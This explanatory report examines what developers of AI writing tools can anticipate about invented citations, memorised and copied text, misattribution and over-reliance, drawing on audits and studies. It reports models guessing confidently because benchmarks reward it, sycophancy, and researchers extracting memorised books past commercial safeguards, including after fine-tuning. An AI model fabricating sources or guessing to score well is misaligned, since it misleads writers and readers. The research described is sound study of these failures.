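# What developers of AI writing tools are expected to anticipate: invented citations, plagiarism, misattribution and over-reliance

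## AI writing tools, who develops them, and the four main concerns

AI writing tools generate or rewrite text for a user. They include grammar checkers that suggest better words, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and assistants inside word processors that write whole documents. Google announced one such assistant in March 2026 in *New ways to create faster with Gemini*. A Google Docs user can ask for a neighbourhood newsletter and get a first draft that draws on emails, the web and meeting minutes in the user's own files. Another command, "Match writing style", makes the text sound like the user. Some chatbots also do research before they write. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists a "deep research" mode that gives cited answers from many sources.

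Writing is one of the main uses of chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over about a million messages from consumer accounts and found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people used ChatGPT by August 2026, and writing was still among the leading uses. The large share of editing affects the risks, because a tool that shortens a user's own paragraph has fewer chances to invent a source than one that writes the paragraph from scratch.

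### The parties

A model developer trains the language model that produces the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A product developer builds a writing tool on a model, either its own or another company's. Google does both when it puts its Gemini model into Google Docs, but the model and the product often come from different companies. IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, gives the example of a PDF application that offers to summarise documents. The user sees the application's brand, but a company such as OpenAI typically runs the model.

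For example, Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Azure among the outside companies that supply its platform with generative AI or host models for it. The list does not show which features use which models, so a user who gets a false citation cannot tell from it whose model wrote the text.

The writer is the person who uses the tool and puts their name to the result. The reader is anyone who depends on the text, such as a teacher, editor, judge or customer. There are also the people whose words or names appear in the output, such as someone whose passage the model copies or a scholar it cites. They usually have no dealings with either developer and may never learn that the text exists.

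Model developers tell the other parties about their models largely through two kinds of document. One is the model card, a published report on a model's tests, limits and intended uses. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record with sections on intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test results and caveats. They modelled the out-of-scope section on the warning labels on food and toys. Developers of large models now publish much longer versions, often called "system cards".

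A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules on what customers and users may do with its models. It applies to companies that build products on a model and to people who use a chatbot.

### How a model writes a reference

A language model produces text by computing a probability for every token (roughly three-quarters of an English word) that might come next, given the words so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model learns these probabilities in training, first by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text and then by learning to give responses that score well with graders. It can easily reproduce the form of a reference because that form hardly varies and consists of surnames, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. When a user asks for a source on a subject, the likely next tokens are the surnames of people who publish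 on it, then a plausible year, then a typical title for such a paper. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a blend of real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues. Nothing in the process checks that blend against a library catalogue. Whether particular people wrote a particular paper is the kind of fact that, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, patterns alone cannot predict.

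Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. The word does not imply deceit, and Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that this absence of intent separates hallucinations from much human misinformation. Retrieval, in which the tool looks up documents while it answers, helps because it adds real titles and links to the text the model works from. But the model still writes the reference token by token, and it can get details wrong even when the search finds the right page.

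### The four concerns

People use the term "invented citations" for three different faults. An invented reference points to a work that does not exist. A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details such as the authors, year or title wrong. An unsupported citation points to a real work, perhaps with every detail correct, that does not support the claim it is cited for.

Researchers define fake citations differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. Xu and colleagues' checker looks only at titles and passes a reference if a search finds a title more than 90% similar. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares title, authors, link, venue and year, and counts a citation as fake if any one of these fails, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints later published in journals. A reference with the right title but the wrong authors would therefore pass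 Xu and colleagues' check and count as fake in *CiteAudit*. Neither test detects unsupported citations, which can be found only by comparing the claim with the cited text.

It is unclear whether models mostly invent citations or mostly distort real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) scored references that its checking system could not verify by how closely they resembled real publications. Only 6% resembled nothing, 31% looked like garbled versions of real titles, and 58% were so close that they were probably real papers that had narrowly missed the cut-off for a match. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a hand count by a researcher named Ansari that found nearly the opposite. Of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 66 were total fabrications and 27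 were partly corrupted. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. Ansari coded citations already known to be fabricated, while the other count started with all references that a search had failed to match, some of which may have been correct.

Plagiarism, too, covers more than one act. A model can store passages from its training text, which is called memorisation, and reproduce them without quotation marks or a source. This wrongs the passage's author, though the user may have no idea it has happened. A user can also hand in new text from the tool as their own work. There may then be no earlier author to wrong, but a teacher or editor who wanted the writer's own effort will object. Software that searches for matching passages can detect copied text but not new text. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* that writing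 with AI challenges traditional notions of authorship and originality, which is one reason people disagree about where help ends and plagiarism begins.

Misattribution means crediting words, claims or advice to a person or source that did not produce them. In late 2024, researchers at Columbia University tested ChatGPT's search function on 200 news citations and got wrong or partly wrong source information for 153 of them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*. A corrupted reference often causes the same harm on a smaller scale, since a wrong author list credits people who did not do the work.

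A tool can also credit AI-written words to a real person. In Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, a journalist describes finding that Grammarly had used the journalist's name for AI editing advice without asking. People can also present AI text as human-written. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay does this, and so does a shop that posts AI-written product reviews as its customers' own, which misleads shoppers even though nobody is claiming credit for the prose.

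Over-reliance is the hardest of the four to define, because people use tools in order to rely on them. The common definition, given by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. Delegation matters a great deal in writing, because a student can submit an error-free essay and still have skipped the practice it was meant to provide. A researcher who uses the same tool to fix commas in a finished article loses no such practice. Rejecting the tool's correct suggestions is the opposite mistake, under-reliance.

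Over-reliance is a matter of behavior, so a person can distrust a tool and still over-rely on it to meet a deadline. Researchers usually measure it by results, counting how many of the tool's errors remain in the finished work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, object that results alone cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. They contrast a user who skims a response and pastes all of it with one who reads it closely and takes only the relevant sentences. If the response is correct, both get accurate text, but only the careful reader had much chance of catching an error.

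Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the tool do one's thinking. They consider the comparison with calculators, which made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic but did little other harm. They respond that a calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, while a language model still makes mistakes and can replace reasoning, judgement and writing all at once.

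### One paragraph with three references

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a paragraph, with three references, on whether later school start times help teenagers sleep, and submits the result under her own name. The paragraph reads well. The first reference names two researchers who study adolescent sleep, but they never wrote the article. The second cites a real article but gives the wrong year and omits a co-author. The third is cited correctly, but the study measured exam grades, not sleep. One sentence in the middle of the paragraph comes almost word for word from a newspaper report in the model's training text.

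The invented article is the easiest fault to catch. The model developer could have trained the model to say that it does not know instead of guessing. The product developer could have made the tool look up each title before showing the paragraph, and the student or her teacher could have done the same by hand in a minute. The missing co-author is more likely to go unnoticed, because a search for the title succeeds, which is reassuring. To find the error, someone or something has to compare every detail. A catalogue does not help with the study of exam grades, so somebody has to read the article, or the tool has to compare the student's claim with its text.

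The student cannot tell that one sentence is copied, because the draft gives no source for it. The model developer has the training text and could compare the output with it, and the product developer could run the draft through a plagiarism checker. The reporter who wrote the sentence would recognise it but will probably never see the essay.

The student knows who wrote the paragraph as a whole, but the teacher cannot settle the question by asking ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that the chatbot cannot reliably identify AI-generated text and may make up an answer when asked whether it wrote an essay.

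A student who submits the paragraph without opening any of the three sources is relying too much on the tool. OpenAI's help page advises users always to verify quotes and references, which leaves the check to the writer, but writers often skip it. In a small survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of those who write papers admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Reviewers can't be relied on to catch the errors either, since 76.7% of those who review papers said they do not inspect references thoroughly. Checking is also slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious citations by hand.

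### Faults of the model and faults of the design

Which developer should act depends partly on where a fault comes from. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues write that factual inaccuracy and algorithmic bias call for "systemic and technical solutions", whereas the design of a writing tool more directly shapes plagiarism, over-reliance, diminished creativity and writers' loss of control over their work. Their prototype, Writor, therefore comments on a student's draft but withholds text that the student could copy. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and rated its approach as equal or superior to that of commercial chatbots. These ratings reflect experts' opinions of the design and don't show whether students who use Writor rely on AI less.

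The line between model developers and product developers is a helpful first guide to responsibility, since a product developer that rents its model can redesign a screen but usually cannot retrain the model. For citations, though, it assigns too much responsibility to the model developer. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three leading models, with web search on, produce the reference entries for 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. When they added a separate step in which the model revised its entry against a record from a bibliographic database, the share rose to 78.3% with no change to the models. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the lookup tool that supplied the corrections had also helped to build the answer key. Even so, a product developer can add such a step without waiting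 for a better model.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace over-reliance to the product's design, to users' habits and to the model's confident tone, humanlike phrasing and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). A warning beside the text box has to counteract all of these. Plagiarism can result from memorisation in the model or from a design decision, such as including a button that writes a whole essay. The use of a journalist's name on AI-written advice is a much simpler case. A more accurate model would not have prevented it, but the product developer could have by asking for permission or leaving the name out.

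## Tests of models: invented references and wrongly credited sources

A developer can foresee invented references before running any test, because these follow from how companies train and grade language models. The fullest argument for this is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at OpenAI, published in *Nature* after a 2025 preprint. They trace hallucination to a first stage of training that leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones, and to later tests that reward it for guessing.

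### Facts that appear only once

The argument begins with an easier task than writing. Suppose a model only has to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements come from its training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random but plausible errors. Any language model can act as such a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It can accept those above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors) and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly must also write badly:

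error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last two terms are usually small. The first is small because most facts have far more wrong versions than right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The second, δ (delta), compares the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their share of the training text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. So if a model misjudges 10% of statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

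Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model that never saw it in training cannot work it out. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong because the training text repeats them many times.

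References are more like birthdays than capitals, because nothing about a paper's subject determines its third author or its page numbers. A model can learn the details of a famous paper from thousands of reference lists, but a rarely cited paper may appear only on its publisher's website. By this argument, models should cite famous papers accurately but often get obscure ones wrong, and they should do worst on papers published after the developer collected the training text. The argument does not fit references exactly, because the proof treats each correct answer as random, whereas titles and journals follow some patterns.

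### Why guessing pays

Further training after pretraining reduces hallucination. But developers also choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks mark each answer either right or wrong. In a preprint, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

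Under such grading, a model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so it maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

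A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and brings back ordinary grading.

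A writer can lose a grade or a job over an invented source, while a missing one may take only a few minutes to find, so a high threshold seems right for references. Guessing does less harm in a pub quiz, and Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every use. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject it.

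### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on hallucination, points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has no notion of truth apart from the training source. If a model learned only from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a true one. A newer version of the framework separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Its authors reply that such errors would only push the hallucination rate higher. That is a fair defence of a minimum rate, but it does not give developers an estimate of how much higher the rate would be. The size of the increase matters for citations because, as Xu and colleagues warn, future models may learn from published papers that already contain invented references.

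The minimum also applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text, and companies can break that match when they train their products further. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Developers can therefore use the theory to identify which references are risky, but not to predict how often a finished product will invent one.

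Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object to treating hallucination as factual error because, they argue, this misses fluent, persuasive text that distorts its subject but passes an accuracy check. An unsupported citation can do that. Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme could mark a whole sentence containing one as wrong but, as they acknowledge in their preprint, it does not distinguish between errors of different sizes.

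### How often models get references wrong

Three audits published in 2026 give an idea of actual rates, though each gave models a different task.

| Audit | Task | What counted as a fault | Faulty references, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | 10 models list references on topics in four academic fields | No close match in three databases on title, authors and year | 11.4% to 56.8% |
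| Xu and colleagues | 13 models list 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science | No title found that is more than 90% similar | 14.23% to 94.93% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 3 models with web search write the full entry for a real paper | Any detail wrong or missing | 46.4% to 53.9% |

The range of 14% to 95% comes from Xu and colleagues' own measurements of 13 models, though later papers often quote it as if it summarised earlier research. A DeepSeek model performed best and Tencent's Hunyuan performed worst. Across all the models, about half of the 331,809 references that the researchers could extract failed the check. When people rechecked 400 of the failures by hand, they found that 98% were faulty.

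The wording of the prompts probably raised these rates. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references in a set format, so a model that could produce only six suitable papers could meet the request only by inventing four more. They describe their results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the models varied in how many references they gave. In response to the same prompts, GPT-5-mini listed 3,555 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout listed 8,952. GPT-5-mini also had the lowest fault rate, perhaps because it stopped when it had no more real papers to list. The larger GPT-5 had a rate of 51% in Xu and colleagues' test. This weakly suggests that asking for a fixed number of references raises the rate, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

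The method of checking affects the measured rate just as much. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* scored every reference out of 100 for its resemblance to a real publication, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as a hallucination. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduced the range across models from 11.4%–56.8% to 9.3%–23.8%. A model with web search separately checked 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were genuine works. The lower range is therefore probably closer to the rate of invented references, while the higher one includes many real works cited with errors and some references that may have been correct.

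The same audit found that newer models do not always do better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the looser cut-off, Anthropic's rate rose less, from 19.2% to 22.8%. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the three audits, so the patterns are now more useful to developers than the exact rates.

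When the researcher asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the ten models produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses. A tool that only answers or edits may therefore carry little risk of inventing references, but a developer who adds a button that asks the model for sources takes on that risk.

### Why the rates vary so widely

Much of the variation fits the prediction about facts that appear only once. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the average fault rate across models ranged from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 22% overall but 97% in digital libraries. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports the lowest rate for AI and language processing (26.6%) and the highest for structural engineering (50.1%), where research appears mainly in subscription journals that leave fewer traces online.

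Models make more errors when they cite recent papers. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, the fault rate rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. The other audit found a rate of 74.1% when prompts asked for "recent and influential" references, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse when asked for recent work. Both figures exceed that audit's overall rate of about 42%, presumably because they cover only some of its prompts.

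Within a single field, ChatGPT also invented more references on less-studied topics. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had it write six literature reviews on mental health. PsyPost, in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, reports that 6% of the references on major depression were invented, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have less published research. Narrower questions also raised the rate, which for binge eating disorder was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments.

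*New sources of inaccuracy?* reports a much lower rate from Volk and colleagues (2025), who asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad consensus and found that only 0.6% of references were invented. The article calls the evidence "episodic", and one such result cannot show that the problem is solved. It is also consistent with the higher rates, because topics with a settled consensus tend to have widely cited standard papers, which appear many times in a model's training data.

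A tool that invents few references can also make many smaller mistakes. Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* reports that in the Deakin study, ChatGPT invented 19.9% of the 176 references and made errors in 45.4% of the 141 real ones. The headline is true only if references with errors count as fabricated, which brings the total to about 56%. Developers who want a useful figure should therefore test their tool on the subjects their customers write about, and count invented references separately from real ones with errors.

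### Tools that search the web

Search should help most with new and obscure papers, since a model cannot have learned them well in training. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model the title and first author of a real paper and asked for the complete reference. The models used search for 97.4% of the references. The researchers compared nine details of each reference, such as the authors, year, journal and page numbers, with publishers' records. They accepted any genuine version of a paper, including preprints.

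The models rarely invented details outright. Only 1.8% of the details had no traceable source, while 10.1% were missing. Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so a failure to search does not explain the lower accuracy on those papers.

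Consulting more sources did not guarantee more accurate references. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per reference and Gemini 8, yet Gemini was more accurate overall. Gemini's accuracy was 9.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether a wrong detail came from a misread web page or from the model's memory, because none of the three companies' interfaces shows this.

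Xu and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect when they turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together. The OpenAI preprint offers a partial explanation: right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

Scholarly references usually include a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the paper, but in these references it was often missing or wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found a correct DOI in 75.5% of the entries that should have had one, and in 52.2% of those for recent papers. Most of the errors were missing DOIs, which are inconvenient but don't send the reader to the wrong page.

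The models also sometimes credited the wrong people or publications. In 94 of 2,793 entries, the journal or conference was plainly wrong. For example, one model named *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of its sister publication, the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. The first author's surname was right in 90.7% of entries, but all the surnames were right in only 79.6%. Inconsistent formatting of names explained some of that gap, and in about a third of the affected entries the model had left out co-authors.

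News may be even harder, as the high error rate in Columbia University's test of ChatGPT's search function suggests. That test covered one product at an early stage, so it is a poor guide to current tools, but it does point to a lasting difficulty for developers. Software can compare a model's citation of a scholarly paper with the paper's official record, whereas a newspaper quotation often has no equivalent record.

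None of the three audits opened the cited works to see whether they supported a claim, so their rates leave out unsupported citations altogether.

### How far developers differ on abstention

Even if grading rewards guessing, leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions it declined. In early December 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had rates of 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model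 in the Intelligence Index*.

These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, the highest of any model. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, about 12% of its answers must have been wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21).

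Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm an error would do. The net score takes away one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. At t = 0.75, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 instead of 67 for the same answers, and a more cautious model with fewer correct answers could overtake it. Caution alone is not enough, though. In an earlier 2026 edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still reach such a rate by declining nearly all the others.

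Models can become both more accurate and less prone to guessing. In that earlier edition, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 73% of the rest. Fable 5.2 answered a larger share correctly and guessed less often, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

These results suggest that benchmarks are only partly to blame for guessing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models behave very differently when they don't know something. Grading may encourage guessing, but a model developer can evidently resist that pressure. The test doesn't ask for references, so a product developer should not assume that a model with a rate of 4% will be equally careful with citations.

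### What the remedies fix

With retrieval, models invent fewer references outright, but in the tests of search, many details were still wrong or missing, especially for recent papers. A developer can deal with many of these errors by checking each reference against a database after the model writes it.

Rao and Callison-Burch built a lookup tool that takes a DOI or similar identifier and returns the publisher's record without any model rewriting it. The results depended on how the models used the tool. When GPT-5 and Claude could call it during a web search, the share of correct details rose by 4.4 percentage points, but 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. When the model instead used the tool to revise a finished reference, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points across all three models, and only 0.8% of the correct details became wrong. In this second design, software also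 compared the titles before each revision so that the model would not copy details from an unrelated paper.

Such a check works best on small errors. In the second design, it fully corrected 57.9% of references with only one or two faults, but only 14.3% of those in which the model had described a different paper altogether. It also can't help with works missing from the database. In the first design, 11.1% of all lookups found nothing, compared with 18.2% of those for AI research, which includes many workshop papers and preprints. The check also doesn't detect citations that fail to support the claims they accompany.

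Failure to find a reference doesn't prove that it is invented. Xu and colleagues' checker was right about 98% of the references it rejected in the models' raw output. Of the 2,530 references it flagged in published papers, only 29% were invalid. About half were genuine works that people could find by hand, and most of the others were websites and similar sources. False alarms made up a larger share of the results because faulty references are much rarer in published papers. In biomedicine, for example, about one paper in 277 contained an invented reference in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A writing tool that checks a user's own bibliography should therefore flag a doubtful reference for the user to check instead of deleting it.

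Language models are poor at checking references. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and let the models search the web. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly all the references, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

A reference is more likely to be real when several models produce it independently. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. Repeating a prompt to the same model had a similar effect. References that appeared in at least two of three attempts were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. Invented references vary between attempts, while well-known real ones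 recur. Keeping only references that recur across models or attempts also removes genuine but obscure papers. The models in that audit already favoured famous work. The typical real paper they cited had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields.

The simplest way to discourage a model from guessing is to tell it to decline when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Developers can also reward "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss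 of performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments used general questions and mathematics problems, so it is uncertain how well the methods work for references. Abstention also does not prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence, and it leaves the user without a source. But a model can instead give a partial reference, with the title and authors if its confidence in them is high, and leave the page numbers blank for the database or the user to fill in.

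## Tests of models: copied text and plagiarism

A model can reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appears hundreds of times in its training text, so copying mostly affects widely reprinted material, such as famous novels, song lyrics and standard definitions. Models tend to get a fact wrong if it appears in the training text only once.

Some tests measure how much protected text a determined user can extract from a model. Others measure how much existing text appears in response to an innocent request, such as one for a travel article. The second kind matters more to most writers, who may unknowingly hand in copied sentences. But the first kind shows what a model has stored, and one court has treated the storage itself as copying.

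### How models memorise passages

Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each successive token in a passage slightly more probable. One exposure usually changes little, but if the passage appears many times, the adjustments add up until each token makes the next almost certain. Given the opening words, the model may then produce the rest.

Exact copying of a long passage requires very high probabilities, because the chance of reproducing the whole passage is the product of the chances for its tokens:

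P(passage, given its opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of the 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) in a passage, it will produce the exact passage only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so about 61% of the time. A long exact match is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, and researchers treat it as evidence of memorisation.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested what causes models to memorise text. They trained a set of models on ordinary web text and inserted extra passages from books, Wikipedia and other sources up to 256 times each. They chose the number of repeats at random to separate the effect of repetition from that of a passage being easy to predict. More repeats led to stronger memorisation, and a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) needed fewer repeats than one with 1 billion. With five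 times as much training text overall, the same number of repeats had a weaker effect. Models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised those from the last quarter especially well.

The exact counts may not apply to commercial models, which train on far more text, but the pattern agrees with earlier work. A 2025 survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with repetition, and that models seldom memorise text that appears rarely in their training data.

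Researchers can measure memorisation by having a model generate text and searching it for runs of words that match existing text. They can also take a known passage and calculate the probability that the model would continue it exactly. This finds memorised text that might not appear in a few attempts, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders often lack for commercial products. Different measures can give different results. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, a model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to passages that did not appear there, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until passages appeared 16 times.

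### What a determined tester can recover

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand attempts, which is far above chance. In a novel published after the models' training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met this threshold.

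Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books, but almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was among those who sued Meta, the share was below 0.4% in every model tested. A developer that reports only an average can therefore miss a few works that its model has memorised almost completely. Famous books are probably memorised more mainly because their text appears more often in the training data. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, their models memorised both about equally well.

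Commercial products have safeguards against this kind of copying, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from four commercial models. They usually recovered 10% of a book or less, but they extracted nearly all of two copyrighted books from one model.

Developers who customise a model can weaken its safeguards against copying. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the standard version of GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from the 81 books they tested. They then trained it and two other models further on a task that would suit a fiction-writing assistant. The models began to reproduce long passages, some of more than 460 words, including passages by authors whose work was not in the added training text. Further training on machine-written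 stories led to very little copying.

This suggests that safety training hides memorised text without removing it. A company that customises a rented model therefore needs to test it again for copying, rather than rely on the model developer's tests of the original. The company's choice of training text may affect the result.

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in its suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple queries. The court held that storing the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law, but it dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had credited altered lyrics to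 the real authors. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require output filters, licences or retraining. OpenAI appealed in December 2025 (MME, 2026), and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In 2026 the same regional court ruled against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the Suno ruling contradicts a UK ruling on whether models contain copies. Judges in two US cases found that training can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, but Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work.

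### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

Aerni, Rando and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of ordinary requests, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave chatbots 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including satire, tutorials, book reviews and recommendation letters. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for any run of at least 50 characters, or about nine words, that also appeared in the answers. They did not count text that a model had repeated from the prompt.

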